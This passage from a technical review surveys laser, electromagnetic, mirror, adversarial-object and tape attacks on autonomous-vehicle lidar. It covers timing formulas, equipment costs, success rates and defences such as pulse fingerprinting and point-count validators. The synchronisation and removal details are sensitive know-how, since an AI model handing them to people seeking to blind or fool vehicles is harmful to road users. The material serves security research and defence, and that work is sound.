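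## Laser and electromagnetic attacks measured on real sensors

The false cars in ATLAS require an attacker to put hundreds of points in chosen places, and only experiments on working lidars can show whether anyone can do that. Researchers controlled about 10 false points in 2017, 60 in 2019 and 200 in 2020, and several groups have reported thousands since 2023. Nearly all the early experiments used the same lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16, which spins and fires 16 lasers one after another at regular intervals. Many newer lidars fire differently, and some of the best-known results do not hold for them.

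### Relaying pulses, then predicting them

Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues presented the first attack in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015). They caught the pulses of an Ibeo lidar and sent copies back after a short delay, and the lidar reported a wall of false points. To create a point at distance l with a device at distance s, the attacker has to wait

delay = 2 × (l − s) / c

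A device 20 metres from the car can create a false point at 35 metres by waiting 100 nanoseconds before sending back a copy of the lidar pulse. To create a point at 10 metres, it would have to send the copy 67 nanoseconds before the original pulse arrived. The false wall therefore always appeared farther from the car than the attacker.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017) overcame this limit on a VLP-16 in *Illusion and Dazzle*. If a lidar fires regularly, an attacker can observe one shot, predict the next, and time a false pulse to arrive just after it. The false point can then appear closer than the attacker. Most later work depends on this synchronised attack. It requires the lidar's firing times and pulse shape to be predictable, and in 2017 the researchers found no automotive lidar whose specification included random pulse shapes.

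They also explained why an attacker can affect more than a thin slice of the view. A spinning lidar needs to accept light only from the direction in which it has just fired, because it barely turns before the light returns. A VLP-16 at its top speed of 20 turns a second rotates by only 0.0048 degrees in the 0.67 microseconds that light takes to travel 100 metres and back. But real receivers accept light from a far wider angle. Later experiments put false points across more than 80 degrees of a VLP-16's view. Shin and colleagues also saw false points in directions away from their light source, probably because the curved cover glass reflected or bent the light. An attacker in the next lane might use this effect to create points in the lane ahead of the victim.

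The same researchers tried dazzling the lidar with continuous light. Above a certain brightness, a photodetector saturates, meaning extra light no longer changes its output, so it cannot register an echo. Weak light produced scattered false points, and strong light erased everything in one direction. Every photodetector has such a limit, so manufacturers cannot rule out saturation. The attacker's main obstacle is power. According to Sato and colleagues, the demonstration hid a metal plate about 40 centimetres across for less than four seconds.

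### Removing objects through the minimum range

Hiding an object can be easier than creating a convincing one, because the false points need no particular shape. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) showed this. By default, spinning lidars usually keep only the strongest echo of each pulse. The attacker sends a strong pulse that arrives almost immediately after the lidar fires. The lidar keeps this pulse instead of the weaker echo from the real object, then discards the false reading because it is below the minimum range.

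The attack needs synchronisation but tolerates some timing error, because any false distance below the minimum will do. The VLP-16 discards points nearer than 40 centimetres, so the false pulse must arrive within about 2.7 nanoseconds of the lidar's shot. The Apollo driving software discards points nearer than 90 centimetres, which widens the window to about 6 nanoseconds. Sato and colleagues point out that one newer lidar, Hesai's XT32, measures down to zero distance and so lacks this weakness. That helps only if the driving software also keeps the nearby points.

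Indoors, at 2.5 metres, Cao and colleagues removed all the points in a sector 45 degrees wide, or about 3,600 points. A much narrower sector is enough to hide a distant object. Its width at distance R is

2 × R × sin(θ / 2)

where θ is its angle, so 5 degrees cover 3.5 metres at a distance of 40 metres. That would hide the parked car of the earlier examples, provided that the attacker's light still reached the lidar with enough strength.

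The researchers tested the attack outdoors at distances of up to 10 metres, and it removed fewer points as the distance grew. In one test, a pedestrian crossed 4 metres in front of a stationary car with the laser 8 metres away. The pedestrian vanished from the point cloud when entering the attacked sector and reappeared when leaving it, about 17 seconds later.

The researchers then applied the measured effect to 200 recorded scenes from the KITTI dataset. PointPillars stopped detecting cars once the attack had cleared 6 degrees and pedestrians once it had cleared 2 degrees, although covering the objects completely took 24 and 8 degrees. Two systems that combined lidar and camera data also missed most cars when 15 degrees were cleared. The share of cars found fell from 72 to 8 percent in one and from 82 to 6 percent in the other.

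### Better optics and the first chosen shapes

The attack devices of 2019 and 2020 produced at most 200 points over less than 8 degrees, while imitating a complete car just ahead takes about 2,000 points over 15 degrees. The early attacks therefore relied on detectors that accept sparse patterns.

*PLA-LiDAR* (2023) raised the number to 4,200. It used lasers, whereas the similarly named *PhantomLiDAR* used electromagnetic interference. Its equipment measured the victim lidar's scanning cycle and converted the coordinates of a desired shape into a sequence of timed pulses. In tests on two commercial lidars and three detectors, the researchers created false objects and hid real ones. Some attacks replayed recorded shapes, and others used shapes optimised within the physical limits of the equipment.

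Sato and colleagues injected 6,523 points into the VLP-16 from 2 metres indoors and still 6,131 from 10 metres, mainly by keeping the laser beam parallel. A spreading beam loses intensity with distance, and a converging one is hard to aim. Sato's group suspects that a spreading beam, not sunlight, caused the losses that Cao and colleagues measured with distance and in daylight. However, the Sato group's own daytime test is weak evidence about sunlight, because the stated light level is 70 lux, about as bright as a dim corridor. The figure may be a misprint for 70,000.

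Researchers also made the VLP-16 lidar produce false points in the shapes of a car, a person and written text. Individual points missed their intended distance by about 10 centimetres, and the whole shape moved back and forth by about 35 centimetres from scan to scan. These correspond to timing errors of 0.7 and 2.3 nanoseconds. Earlier studies had assumed such control without demonstrating it, and some had assumed much larger errors. An attacker who can inject a complete car pattern does not need a detector that accepts sparse ones, so defences that look for unnaturally few points lose much of their value.

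False lidar points can mislead a vehicle about its own position, even if they do not resemble an object. Many vehicles estimate their position by matching each lidar scan to earlier scans or a map. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) attacked this matching with false points whose shape and movement suggest that the vehicle moved differently from how it really did. The attack worked in real urban and indoor settings, where earlier laser attacks on localisation often failed because the surroundings contained many real features to match. A wrong position could send a vehicle out of its lane even if its detector recognises every car correctly.

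### Seven lidars under attack

Sato and colleagues studied nine lidars, three from an older generation and six newer ones, and report point counts for seven. For the two older models among those seven, they injected points with synchronised pulses. They could not predict the firing or the pulse pattern of the newer models, so they fired rapid pulses without synchronisation. The last column gives the results of high-frequency removal, which the next part explains.

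| Lidar | Feature that hinders control | Points injected | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| RoboSense Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| Intel L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 | about 206,000 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 28 | 28 |
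| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |

The Horizon received almost three times as many false points as the VLP-16, but the attacker could not arrange them into a chosen shape. The Horizon's firing times vary so much that a false point can appear up to 45 metres in front of or behind its intended position. If the points spread evenly over those 90 metres, fewer than 5 in 100 would fall within the length of a car. In the experiment, the outline of the laboratory disappeared into noise. The number of false points indicates how many measurements an attacker can spoil, which matters for removing real objects but is little guide to whether the attacker can inject fake ones.

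The VLP-32c fires regularly, but a false pulse reaches both active receivers and creates two points at the same distance. An attacker can therefore add many points, but only in pairs. Of the seven lidars, only the VLP-16 let an attacker create chosen shapes, and earlier researchers had based their assumptions on that model. Zhang and colleagues say the synchronised attacker in ATLAS needs only publicly available scan patterns, but this attacker fits the VLP-16 much better than the newer sensors.

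Some evidence suggests that the VLP-16 is not unique. *PhantomLiDAR* lists RoboSense's RS-16 as a lidar with timing randomisation, but reports injecting the shape of a pedestrian into it. It also names the VLP-16 and the RS-16 as the two lidars in the best earlier laser attack, apparently *PLA-LiDAR*. The RS-16's timing may vary too little to spoil a shape. A developer therefore cannot rule out a synchronised attack from a label such as "timing randomisation" in a data sheet, and needs to measure how large and how predictable the variation is.

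The 28 points on the OS1-32 do not prove that its design is strong. This lidar uses light with a wavelength of 865 nanometres, but the attackers could not buy a sufficiently powerful laser at that wavelength, so they used one at 905, the most common wavelength in lidars. The sensor's protection depended on the market for laser parts, and it would weaken if more manufacturers chose 865 nanometres. The L515 also uses an unusual wavelength, but it has no filter against other light, so the 905-nanometre laser worked on it.

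### High-frequency removal

Sato and colleagues developed high-frequency removal for lidars that an attacker cannot synchronise with. The laser fires more often than the lidar does, so a false pulse falls into every listening window without any knowledge of the firing times. It outshines the real echo and moves the point to a random distance between zero and

c / (2 × f)

where f is the number of false pulses per second. Some points end up outside the lidar's range and disappear, and the others scatter along their beams. Either way the object loses its shape.

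The L515 lost about 206,000 points but gained only 321, probably because its range is 9 metres and most of the displaced points fell outside it. The Horizon has a range of 260 metres, so the displaced points stayed visible, and it lost and gained almost equal numbers of points.

Faster firing heats the laser and weakens its pulses, so the number of removed points peaked at a certain rate and then fell. Removal is strongest in the centre of the illuminated sector and fades towards its edges. On the VLP-16, the method removed 78 percent of the points in the affected sector, compared with 97 percent for synchronised removal through the minimum range. In an earlier account of the work, *WIP* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues reported removing more than 72 percent of the points in an area of 10 by 10 metres. This was enough to make Apollo's detector miss all five real vehicles standing in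 front of the lidar in each of 100 scans, over more than 10 seconds.

High-frequency removal hides objects but leaves conspicuous noise. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the remaining points as nearly random and statistically indistinguishable from genuine ones if software examines only the point cloud. "Indistinguishable" seems too strong for lidars that also report brightness. Sato and colleagues counted false points by their brightness, which exceeded 200 on a scale to 255, while the laboratory walls stayed below 70. A driving system could use the same difference to recognise the attack, but this would not reveal the hidden object.

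### How much randomisation and fingerprinting help

Sato and colleagues used these measurements to simulate the attack's effect on detection. They placed a false car up to 14 metres ahead in KITTI scenes and moved each point along its beam by the errors measured for each lidar. They tested five detector designs trained on the same data, and also tested versions of one design, PointPillars, trained on five datasets.

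Without randomisation, the five designs reported the false car in 80 to 100 percent of cases. With it, their average rates fell to between 16 and 34 percent. The choice of training data made a larger difference, as the success rates against PointPillars show:

| Timing variation as in | Standard deviation | KITTI | Lyft | nuScenes | Waymo | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 (none) | 0 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
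| Helios | 1.5 m | 2% | 100% | 100% | 26% | 48% |
| L515 | 7.5 m | 0% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Horizon | 26 m | 39% | 96% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| OS1-32 | 33 m | 47% | 99% | 100% | 12% | 0% |
| Leddar Pixell | 110 m | 60% | 96% | 100% | 36% | 1% |

The version trained on nuScenes detected the false car every time, even when the timing scattered its points over more than 100 metres. The lenient success rule, which counts any overlapping box, may explain part of this. Measuring the detection rate in the same scenes without false points would show how many of these boxes the attack caused.

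Sato and colleagues recommend making the variation as large as possible. Their figures clearly support some variation but do not show that more is always better. Against the versions trained on KITTI and Waymo, the attack was least effective at 7.5 metres and more effective at larger values.

Fingerprinting looks weak against injection in the simulation, but the test favours the attacker. In measurements on the XT32, random false pulses matched the gap between the sensor's paired pulses often enough to create 113 points. When the researchers reduced a simulated false car to 100 randomly chosen points, the attack's success rate fell by only 3 percent on average. But the 113 points lay across about 34 degrees, so a car 15 degrees wide would have received only about 50 of them. The researchers also assumed that the attacker could place the points on the car's surface, which nobody did on the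 XT32. Researchers have since adapted laser attacks to fingerprinted lidars, and a later section describes their tests.

Fingerprinting works much better against removal attacks, because most of the real points survive. It lowered the attack success rate by 63 percent on average compared with the VLP-16, while the Helios's timing randomisation lowered it by 35 percent. A fingerprint lets the lidar reject most false pulses, while randomisation only scatters them. More complex fingerprints would need more pulses for each measurement, and eye-safety rules limit the total power. Splitting that power among N pulses reduces the range to roughly 1/√N of its single-pulse value, so using four pulses would halve it.

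### Electromagnetic interference

*PhantomLiDAR* attacks lidars with radio signals rather than light. Wires and circuit traces inside a lidar act as unintended antennas, and a strong signal at the right frequency induces false voltages in them. Researchers at Zhejiang University tested three spinning lidars and two with MEMS mirrors, and found four effects.

The mildest effect was a distance error of about 10 centimetres, which occurred in four of the five lidars. When the researchers added such errors to KITTI recordings, five detectors kept more than 92 percent of their normal average precision.

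Removing points was more serious and worked on all five lidars, although only the VLP-16 and the RS-16 lost all their points. The researchers distinguished two causes by slowly weakening the signal. At some frequencies the points returned gradually, as expected if the signal had been drowning out the echoes in the receiver. At others, where the signal had disturbed the sensors that monitor the lidar's own condition, the points all returned suddenly. A temperature reading that should have been about 40 degrees Celsius jumped between −200 and 150, and the lidar apparently rejected its measurements as a precaution.

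The same kind of safety function made it possible to switch lidars off. Interference with the part that measures rotation made the VLP-16 report 19 turns a minute instead of 600, and it shut down. It stayed off after the interference ended, until someone restarted it. This shutdown is an exception to the description in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* of attacks from outside the sensor as needing continuous interaction. The attack worked only on the VLP-16 and the RS-M1, at 30 and 50 centimetres, so an attacker would have to reach the car while it stood still, for example at a red light.

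Injecting points required synchronisation, as it does with a laser. The researchers injected more than 16,500 points in almost every direction around the VLP-16, and call this five times the best laser result. Sato and colleagues had injected 7,950 points with a laser outdoors, so the advantage is closer to a factor of two.

Radio waves are much easier to aim than a laser. At 1 metre, the attack still hid a car when the antenna pointed 35 degrees to the side. But its range is short. It worked from any angle within 1.5 metres, and it reached at most 5.5 metres, from almost straight ahead. The laboratory equipment cost more than $50,000, but a set costing less than $200 produced every effect on the VLP-16 except injection.

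Pulse fingerprints and irregular timing give little protection against this attack. Three of the lidars that lost points, the RS-Bpearl, RS-M1 and RS-M1P, had both. Fingerprinting checks incoming light, but this attack disturbs the electronics behind the receiver. Shielding and filters address it more directly but add cost.

### From the bench to a moving car

A bench test can show that a particular signal overrides a particular lidar's measurements at a given distance. On the road, the attacker must also keep the signal on a sensor that moves and vibrates, and the car's other lidars may still detect objects from positions the signal does not reach.

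The first tests with moving vehicles covered short distances at low speed. Cao and colleagues drove a car with a VLP-16 lidar at about 5 kilometres an hour towards a traffic cone 5 metres away, while a camera-guided laser beside the path tracked the sensor. The attack removed at least 90 percent of the cone's points in 92.7 percent of cases, and all of them in 83.6 percent. Imprecise aiming caused the failures. With a fast car, the attacker would have less time and would have to start the attack from much farther away.

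*PhantomLiDAR* tested attacks meant to hide the attacker's own car, at driving speeds below 10 kilometres an hour. The attacks succeeded in 436 of 500 scans during close following, and in 167 of 200 from the roadside, within 4 metres, while the victim turned. Each figure comes from only five drives, and neighbouring scans resemble each other, so the rates are less certain than the number of scans suggests. The study did not test a commercial autonomous vehicle.

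Both laser studies used a simulator to estimate what would happen at higher speeds. Cao and colleagues let Apollo accelerate to 32 kilometres an hour towards a pedestrian or a stopped car and deleted every point in a sector 5 or 10 degrees wide. The car could collide even when the obstacle was inside that sector for only 40 percent of the journey. If an obstacle reappears at a distance shorter than

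v² / (2 × a)

where v is the speed and a the deceleration, braking comes too late. At 32 kilometres an hour and 6 metres per second squared, that distance is 6.6 metres. But Apollo normally stopped more than 10 metres before the obstacle, so the simulated attacks had to begin farther away than that, and 10 metres was the greatest distance at which the researchers had removed points with their laser.

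Sato and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stationary car at 40 kilometres an hour, with ten runs for each lidar and starting distance. They used the removal rates they had measured instead of assuming that the attack deleted everything. Without an attack, the approaching car always stopped. When removal began 18 metres before the stationary car, about 1.6 seconds away, every run with the VLP-16, VLP-32c or Helios ended in a collision. None of the 70 runs with the XT32 did, although the attack had fooled one detector in up to 32 percent of cases. The gaps in detection were probably too short for the tracking software to lose the stationary car. They assumed that the laser stayed on target throughout the approach, which neither group had shown at that speed.

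## Objects, mirrors and materials that mislead lidar

Laser and radio attacks need a transmitter operating as the car passes. A shaped object, a mirror or a strip of tape needs no transmitter, so an attacker can place it at night and leave. The light reaching the lidar is also its own, so timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting do not reject it. Every echo has the right pattern and has really travelled to a surface and back. However, the attacker has less control. A roadside mirror affects every lidar-equipped car that passes, works only from certain distances, and stands where people can see it.

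### Shaping an object with a simulated lidar

The digital attacks described earlier moved points directly, but someone who makes an object can change only its shape, which affects where the beams hit it and therefore where the points appear. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) presented LiDAR-Adv, a method for optimising an object's shape, and used it against Apollo.

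The method starts with a cube whose surface consists of many small triangles. A simulated lidar sends out beams in the same directions as in a recorded scan, calculates where they meet the surface, and deletes the recorded points that the object would hide. Apollo's software processes the resulting scan. The optimiser then moves the corners of the triangles to reduce

detection confidence + λ × distortion of the surface

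The second term is large when neighbouring corners move in different directions or far from their starting points, so it keeps the object smooth enough to print. λ sets the weight of this term.

Gradient methods work only if a tiny change in shape produces a tiny change in the result. Apollo's first processing step does not meet this condition, because it counts the points in each cell of a grid. Moving a point a millimetre within its cell leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives the optimiser no direction. Cao's group replaced the count with one that divides each point among neighbouring cells. A point three tenths of the way from the centre of one cell to the next counts as 0.7 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and moving it another tenth changes the shares to 0.6 and 0.4. The group then brought this approximation closer to Apollo's real count, because objects optimised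 for the first version did not transfer well.

The LiDAR-Adv experiments covered 45 combinations of position and orientation for each object size. In simulation, the method hid objects 50 centimetres wide in 71 percent of cases and objects 75 centimetres wide in 51 percent. An evolutionary search that used only the detector's outputs hid them in 62 and 36 percent of cases, respectively, so keeping the detector's parameters secret would have protected Apollo very little. LiDAR-Adv could also make Apollo mislabel an object, for example as a pedestrian.

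For a physical test, the researchers optimised one object over several positions and angles, 3D-printed it, and drove past it with a 64-beam lidar. Apollo missed the object in all 36 recorded scans. It also missed a plain box in 6 of 18 scans, so the attack may not explain every miss. All 36 scans show the same object, so they are much weaker evidence than 36 separate encounters.

### Cargo that hides the car beneath it

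Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, designed an object that hides a whole car from lidar detectors when placed on its roof, whereas an object that hides only itself conceals an obstacle half a metre wide. They looked for a single shape that would work on any small car in any scene and optimised it over thousands of cars in the KITTI recordings.

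A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for one car and keeps the best. If an attacker suppresses only the best box, the next one takes its place. Tu and colleagues therefore minimised a sum over all boxes near the car:

−IoU × ln(1 − s)

Here, s is a box's confidence score and IoU is its overlap with the correct box. For a box with an overlap of 0.9, lowering the score from 0.8 to 0.45 reduces its contribution to the sum from 1.45 to 0.54. Boxes that fit the car well and have high scores contribute most to the sum, so the optimiser lowers their scores first.

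The best result was a success rate of about 80 percent, against a version of PIXOR, a detector that views the scene from above. Tu and colleagues counted only cars that the detector had found without the object, which excludes ordinary misses. But they also required an overlap of 0.7, as ATLAS does, so some of the "hidden" cars were only misplaced. The success rate depended heavily on whether the attacker had optimised against the right detector:

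| Optimised against | Success on PIXOR | Success on PointRCNN | Success on PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3% | 20.1% | 8.2% |
| PointRCNN | 33.3% | 32.3% | 20.5% |
| PointPillars | 54.9% | 28.4% | 57.5% |

PointRCNN resisted the attack best because it proposes a bounding box for every point on a car. A nearby car returns so many points that an object on its roof can hardly suppress all the boxes, and the attack almost never succeeded close to the lidar. The attack worked better at a distance, where the driving system has more time to correct the error.

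The researchers also tested ordinary rooftop cargo. An unmodified canoe made PIXOR miss 27 percent of the cars it had previously found, and a couch 23 percent. When the optimiser could rotate and shift the items and move their surfaces by up to 3 centimetres, the miss rates rose to 60 percent for the canoe and 69 percent for the couch. PIXOR had learned little about what a loaded car looks like because such cargo is rare in the training data.

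The researchers retrained the detector on scans with random shapes added to car roofs, then optimised a new object against it. The object's success rate was 14 percent, down from 77 before retraining, and the detector's average precision on normal scans rose slightly, from 74.4 to 74.9. The modified canoe still hid a fifth of the cars.

All these figures come from recorded scans and a simulated lidar. "Physically realizable" in the paper's title means that someone could build the object, but the paper reports no test of a built one. LiDAR-Adv has better physical evidence for a less dangerous effect. Guesmi and Shafique describe a later 3D-printed object that evaded camera and lidar together.

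### Where a mirror makes a phantom appear

A mirror sends nearly all of a lidar pulse in one direction instead of scattering it. If the redirected pulse hits a wall, part of the scattered light returns by way of the mirror. The lidar measures the length of the whole path but assumes that it was straight, so it reports

measured distance = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the wall

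in the direction of the mirror.

Suppose a mirror stands 10 metres ahead of a car and turns the beam by 90 degrees, towards a wall 6 metres to the side. The light travels 2 × (10 + 6) = 32 metres and returns after about 107 nanoseconds. The lidar records a point 16 metres straight ahead, 6 metres behind the mirror, where there may be only road. Neighbouring beams hit neighbouring parts of the wall, so together the points look like a solid surface. If the car moves a metre closer to the mirror, the path to the wall shortens by a metre and the phantom surface appears 15 metres away, so it stays in the same place on the road, as a parked car would.

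A phantom always appears behind the mirror, as if the mirror were a window. A mirror that looks 60 centimetres wide from 10 metres away reveals a strip of the phantom 96 centimetres wide at 16 metres from the lidar. To put a phantom in a car's path, the mirror has to stand between the car and that part of the road. This is difficult on a straight road but easier at a corner, where a car about to turn faces the pavement.

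The same geometry can hide an object. A vertical mirror on a level road reflects the road in front of it, so the lidar detects what appears to be level road continuing behind the mirror. The mirror can therefore hide both itself and an object behind it. An ordinary board would also hide the object, but the lidar would still detect the board.

### Mirror tests with a real car

*Seeing is Deceiving* tested both effects outdoors in 2025, using a car with a 128-beam spinning lidar. For the removal test, the researchers placed a traffic cone 4 metres in front of the stationary car and a mirror between them. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at all four mirror angles, and Autoware, an open-source driving system, marked the cone's position as free space.

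To create a phantom object, researchers put an array of mirror tiles at the edge of a junction and drove towards it at 8 kilometres an hour. With two tiles, Autoware's detector reported an unknown object. With four, it reported a car with 65 percent confidence, and with six, the confidence rose to 74 percent. A larger mirror shows more of the reflected surface, so more points reach the detector.

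The researchers then let Autoware drive the car. It stopped for the phantom in every attack they counted as successful, but this doesn't show how often attacks failed. The mirror's angle determined when the car stopped. At one extreme, the phantom appeared well before the turn. At the other, it appeared within a few metres when the car had almost completed the turn, causing an abrupt stop.

The tests show that the error can make the vehicle brake, but not that it endangers anyone, because stopping from 8 kilometres an hour takes less than half a metre under firm braking. At higher speeds a sudden stop would be more dangerous, but the attack would be harder. The coefficients the researchers fitted to their measurements imply that the phantom appears over only 2 to 3 metres of the approach. The lidar completes 10 or more scans over that distance at 8 kilometres an hour, about 4 or 5 at 20 kilometres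 an hour, and only about 2 at 50. Tracking software might discard an object that appears in only two scans.

The collisions in the study happened only in the CARLA simulator. The attacked car braked from about 25 kilometres an hour to a standstill in roughly a second, and a car behind ran into it in all three mirror configurations reported. That outcome depends largely on how closely the simulated follower drove and how fast it reacted. The model of the phantom is also questionable, because its formula for the sideways position contains tan(2θ), where θ is the mirror's angle. This term is undefined at 45 degrees, one of the three angles tested.

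The researchers propose checking lidar detections with a thermal camera. In their images, the phantom's location was the same temperature as the surrounding road, and the mirror hiding the cone showed up as a cool rectangle on warm asphalt. But a real object can also be the same temperature as the road, so a missing heat signature does not prove that nothing is there.

### Gaps that look like cars

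An object blocks lidar beams that would have hit the ground behind it, leaving an empty area, or shadow, in the point cloud. A car with an adversarial object on its roof leaves a shadow even if the detector misses the car. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) proposes finding hidden cars by looking for their shadows. In 2025, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues showed in *Invisible but Detected* that a shadow can also be produced without a car.

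The Shadow Hack attack uses a flat sheet on the road that returns almost no light to the lidar. This leaves an empty patch in the lidar data that resembles the shadow of a car, and some detectors report a car there. They do so because the people who labelled the KITTI dataset marked cars they could see in the camera image even when the lidar had barely registered them. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 contain no lidar points and about 2,800 contain ten or fewer. A detector trained on these labels learns that an empty patch of a certain shape may be a car.

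Mirror sheets were the most effective at creating gaps. On each of five lidars, including one that steers its beam with a MEMS mirror, they removed an average of 96 to 100 percent of the points. Infrared-absorbing cloth worked well only on the VLP-16. The researchers attribute the difference to the mirror's ability to redirect light regardless of wavelength.

They chose the shape of the gap in simulation, by counting the distances at which PointPillars reported a car. The simulated attack then succeeded nearly every time from 11 to 21 metres against PointPillars, and from 8 to 23 metres against a second detector, SECOND-IoU. Real mirror sheets, scanned 50 times at each distance by a stationary lidar, gave much patchier results:

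| Distance to the sheet | PointPillars | SECOND-IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0% | 0% |
| 10 m | 100% | 98% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% |
| 20 m | 0% | 12% |
| 25 m | 0% | 0% |

The simulation had predicted almost certain success against both detectors at 20 metres. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the real scans. The simulation also assumed a perfect sheet that never returned a point. The confidence threshold was only 0.1, so the detectors reported even very low-confidence boxes. A driving system with a stricter threshold might ignore some of them.

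The attack also depends on the type of detector and its training. It never worked on PointRCNN, which builds its boxes from the points on an object and so cannot build one in an empty patch. It also failed against versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes and Lyft data, which label only cars that contain lidar points. When the researchers relabelled KITTI by a similar rule and retrained PointPillars, the attack became much less effective. This is good evidence that the labels cause the weakness. No similar experiment has yet tested the suspected effect of ground-truth sampling in ATLAS.

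Relabelling has a drawback, because a driving system needs to keep track of cars that briefly disappear behind others. Kobayashi and colleagues instead propose BBValidator, which rejects a detected box if it contains too few points, not counting those in a thin layer at the bottom that may belong to the road. With suitable settings, it rejected the false car in all 111 scans in which the attack had succeeded, and average precision on KITTI stayed within about 0.01 of its original value of 77.29.

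The check could still reject real cars, even though it changed accuracy only slightly. One effective setting required at least 19 points. The geometry in the first section implies that the rear of a real car returns fewer than 19 points beyond about 120 metres, and a partly hidden car may fall below 19 at a much shorter distance. Average precision changes little if the benchmark contains few such cars or the detector already misses them. The researchers also tested only the original attack, not one designed to pass the check.

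### Covering the sensor

*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes the Perspective-Shift attack, in which an attacker changes the sensor's view instead of the road by placing a specific tape over the lidar or a camera. The attacker needs physical contact with the car, but both sensors are accessible from outside. Researchers from Munich presented the attack at VehicleSec, a vehicle security symposium that the computing association USENIX scheduled for 10 and 11 August 2026.

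The name suggests that the tape changes the direction of the light. The lidar would not register a bend in the beam outside its housing, so an attacker could move points sideways, which a false laser pulse cannot do. A bend of 2 degrees would make a car 40 metres ahead appear 1.4 metres to the side of its true position, nearly half the width of a lane. Laskov's account gives no success rates, so it is unclear how reliable the attack is. Unlike a mirror at a junction, the tape travels with the vehicle and could affect every scan until someone removes it, but the operator can inspect the sensor before each trip.

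### Accident or attack

The five attacks make different demands and have different everyday counterparts:

| Attack | Access needed | What people would notice | Dependence on the detector | Accidental counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR-Adv object | The roadside or road | An oddly shaped block | High; optimised for Apollo | An unfamiliar box or piece of debris |
| Rooftop object | The car to be hidden | Strange or ordinary cargo | High; weak transfer between some designs | A canoe or couch |
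| Standing mirror | A suitable corner or the road | A mirror, unless disguised | Probably low; it changes the measurement | Glass, wet roads, glossy cars |
| Shadow Hack | The lane ahead | A sheet resembling a puddle | Very high; depends on the training labels | Possibly a puddle |
| Perspective-Shift | The car's own sensor | Tape on the sensor | Probably low | Dirt or a damaged cover |

The dependence entries for the mirror and the tape are inferred from the physics. *Seeing is Deceiving* tested its phantom on only one detector, CenterPoint, although the false points would reach any detector. It is also uncertain whether a puddle would produce the effect, because Kobayashi's group tested sheets, and water droplets on a sheet spoiled it.

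Several of these errors can occur without an attacker. Apollo missed the plain box in a third of the scans, and PIXOR missed cars under an unmodified canoe. *Seeing is Deceiving* lists glass windows, wet roads and glossy car bodies as surfaces that reflect like mirrors. A shop window and an attacker's mirror can produce the same phantom points, and a recording of the scan would not show whether an attacker had placed the reflecting surface. *SHIFT3D* (2023) generates objects that look plausible but are hard for a detector to recognise. A developer can use these objects to look for ordinary weaknesses, and an attacker could also use them to choose something that nobody would find suspicious.

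The resemblance matters because accidental and deliberate risks call for different estimates of frequency. Suppose that one car in 50,000 carries cargo that makes a detector miss it. A safety engineer could multiply that figure by the number of encounters and by the chance that other sensors also miss the car, and might conclude that the risk is acceptable. The calculation fails if someone deliberately straps the same cargo to a car and leaves it in a traffic lane, because every automated car with that detector that approaches in the lane then faces the rare case. An error that someone can easily reproduce shouldn't be dismissed because it rarely happens by accident.

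The same remedy may still work in both cases. Training with random rooftop shapes makes a detector less vulnerable to attackers and more reliable around cars carrying furniture on their roofs. A developer who sorts errors by intent alone may miss this. The safety team could ignore the mirror because somebody placed it deliberately, while the security team ignores it because nobody broke into the car or sent a false signal.

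## Attacks on moving vehicles and complete driving systems

A car can stop in time even if its detector misses a pedestrian in several scans. The outcome depends on how long the error lasts, how the tracking and planning software handle it, how quickly the car brakes and whether another sensor detects the pedestrian. Most studies do not examine these factors. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review of attacks and defences, found that 74.6 percent of the studies it covered had tested only individual components.

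### From a missed pedestrian to a collision

Tracking software can bridge short gaps in detection. In the driving system used in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), a track starts after a single detection and ends when the object has gone undetected for one second. Once the car has detected a pedestrian, an attacker has to hide the pedestrian for about ten scans in a row before the planning software loses track of the pedestrian. If scans were independent, an attack that hides the pedestrian in 90 percent of scans would succeed in 35 percent of attempts (0.9¹⁰), and one that hides the pedestrian in 98 percent of scans would succeed in 82 percent. Real misses tend to come in runs because consecutive scans resemble each other, so researchers need to report the order of the misses as well as their number.

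The same tracking rule helps an injection attack, because one false detection creates an object that lasts for up to a second. A developer can require three detections in a row, which rejects most false objects that appear only intermittently. But this also delays recognition of a real pedestrian by two scans, during which a car at 60 kilometres an hour travels another 3.3 metres.

Zhang and colleagues found with ATLAS that combining several scans in a detector does little to prolong an error, because the detector depends mostly on the latest scan.

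It is hard to predict from a detector's results whether an error will affect the car's braking. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative attacks that hide objects from cameras against a complete driving system, and none caused a collision or a traffic violation. Attacks designed with the whole system in mind were much more effective. According to the review of sensor attacks by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, lidar removal attacks can lead to a collision under two conditions. The detector must miss the object almost continuously until the car is close to it, and lidar must outweigh the other sensors when the software combines their data.

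### Stopping from 60 kilometres an hour

At 60 kilometres an hour, a car covers 16.67 metres a second. Queensland Government's *stopping distances* assumes that a modern car on a dry, level road can brake at about 7 metres per second squared. Without any delay, the car needs

v² / (2 × a) = 16.67² / (2 × 7) = 19.8 metres

to stop. If one second passes before the brakes act, the distance becomes

v × t + v² / (2 × a) = 16.7 + 19.8 = 36.5 metres

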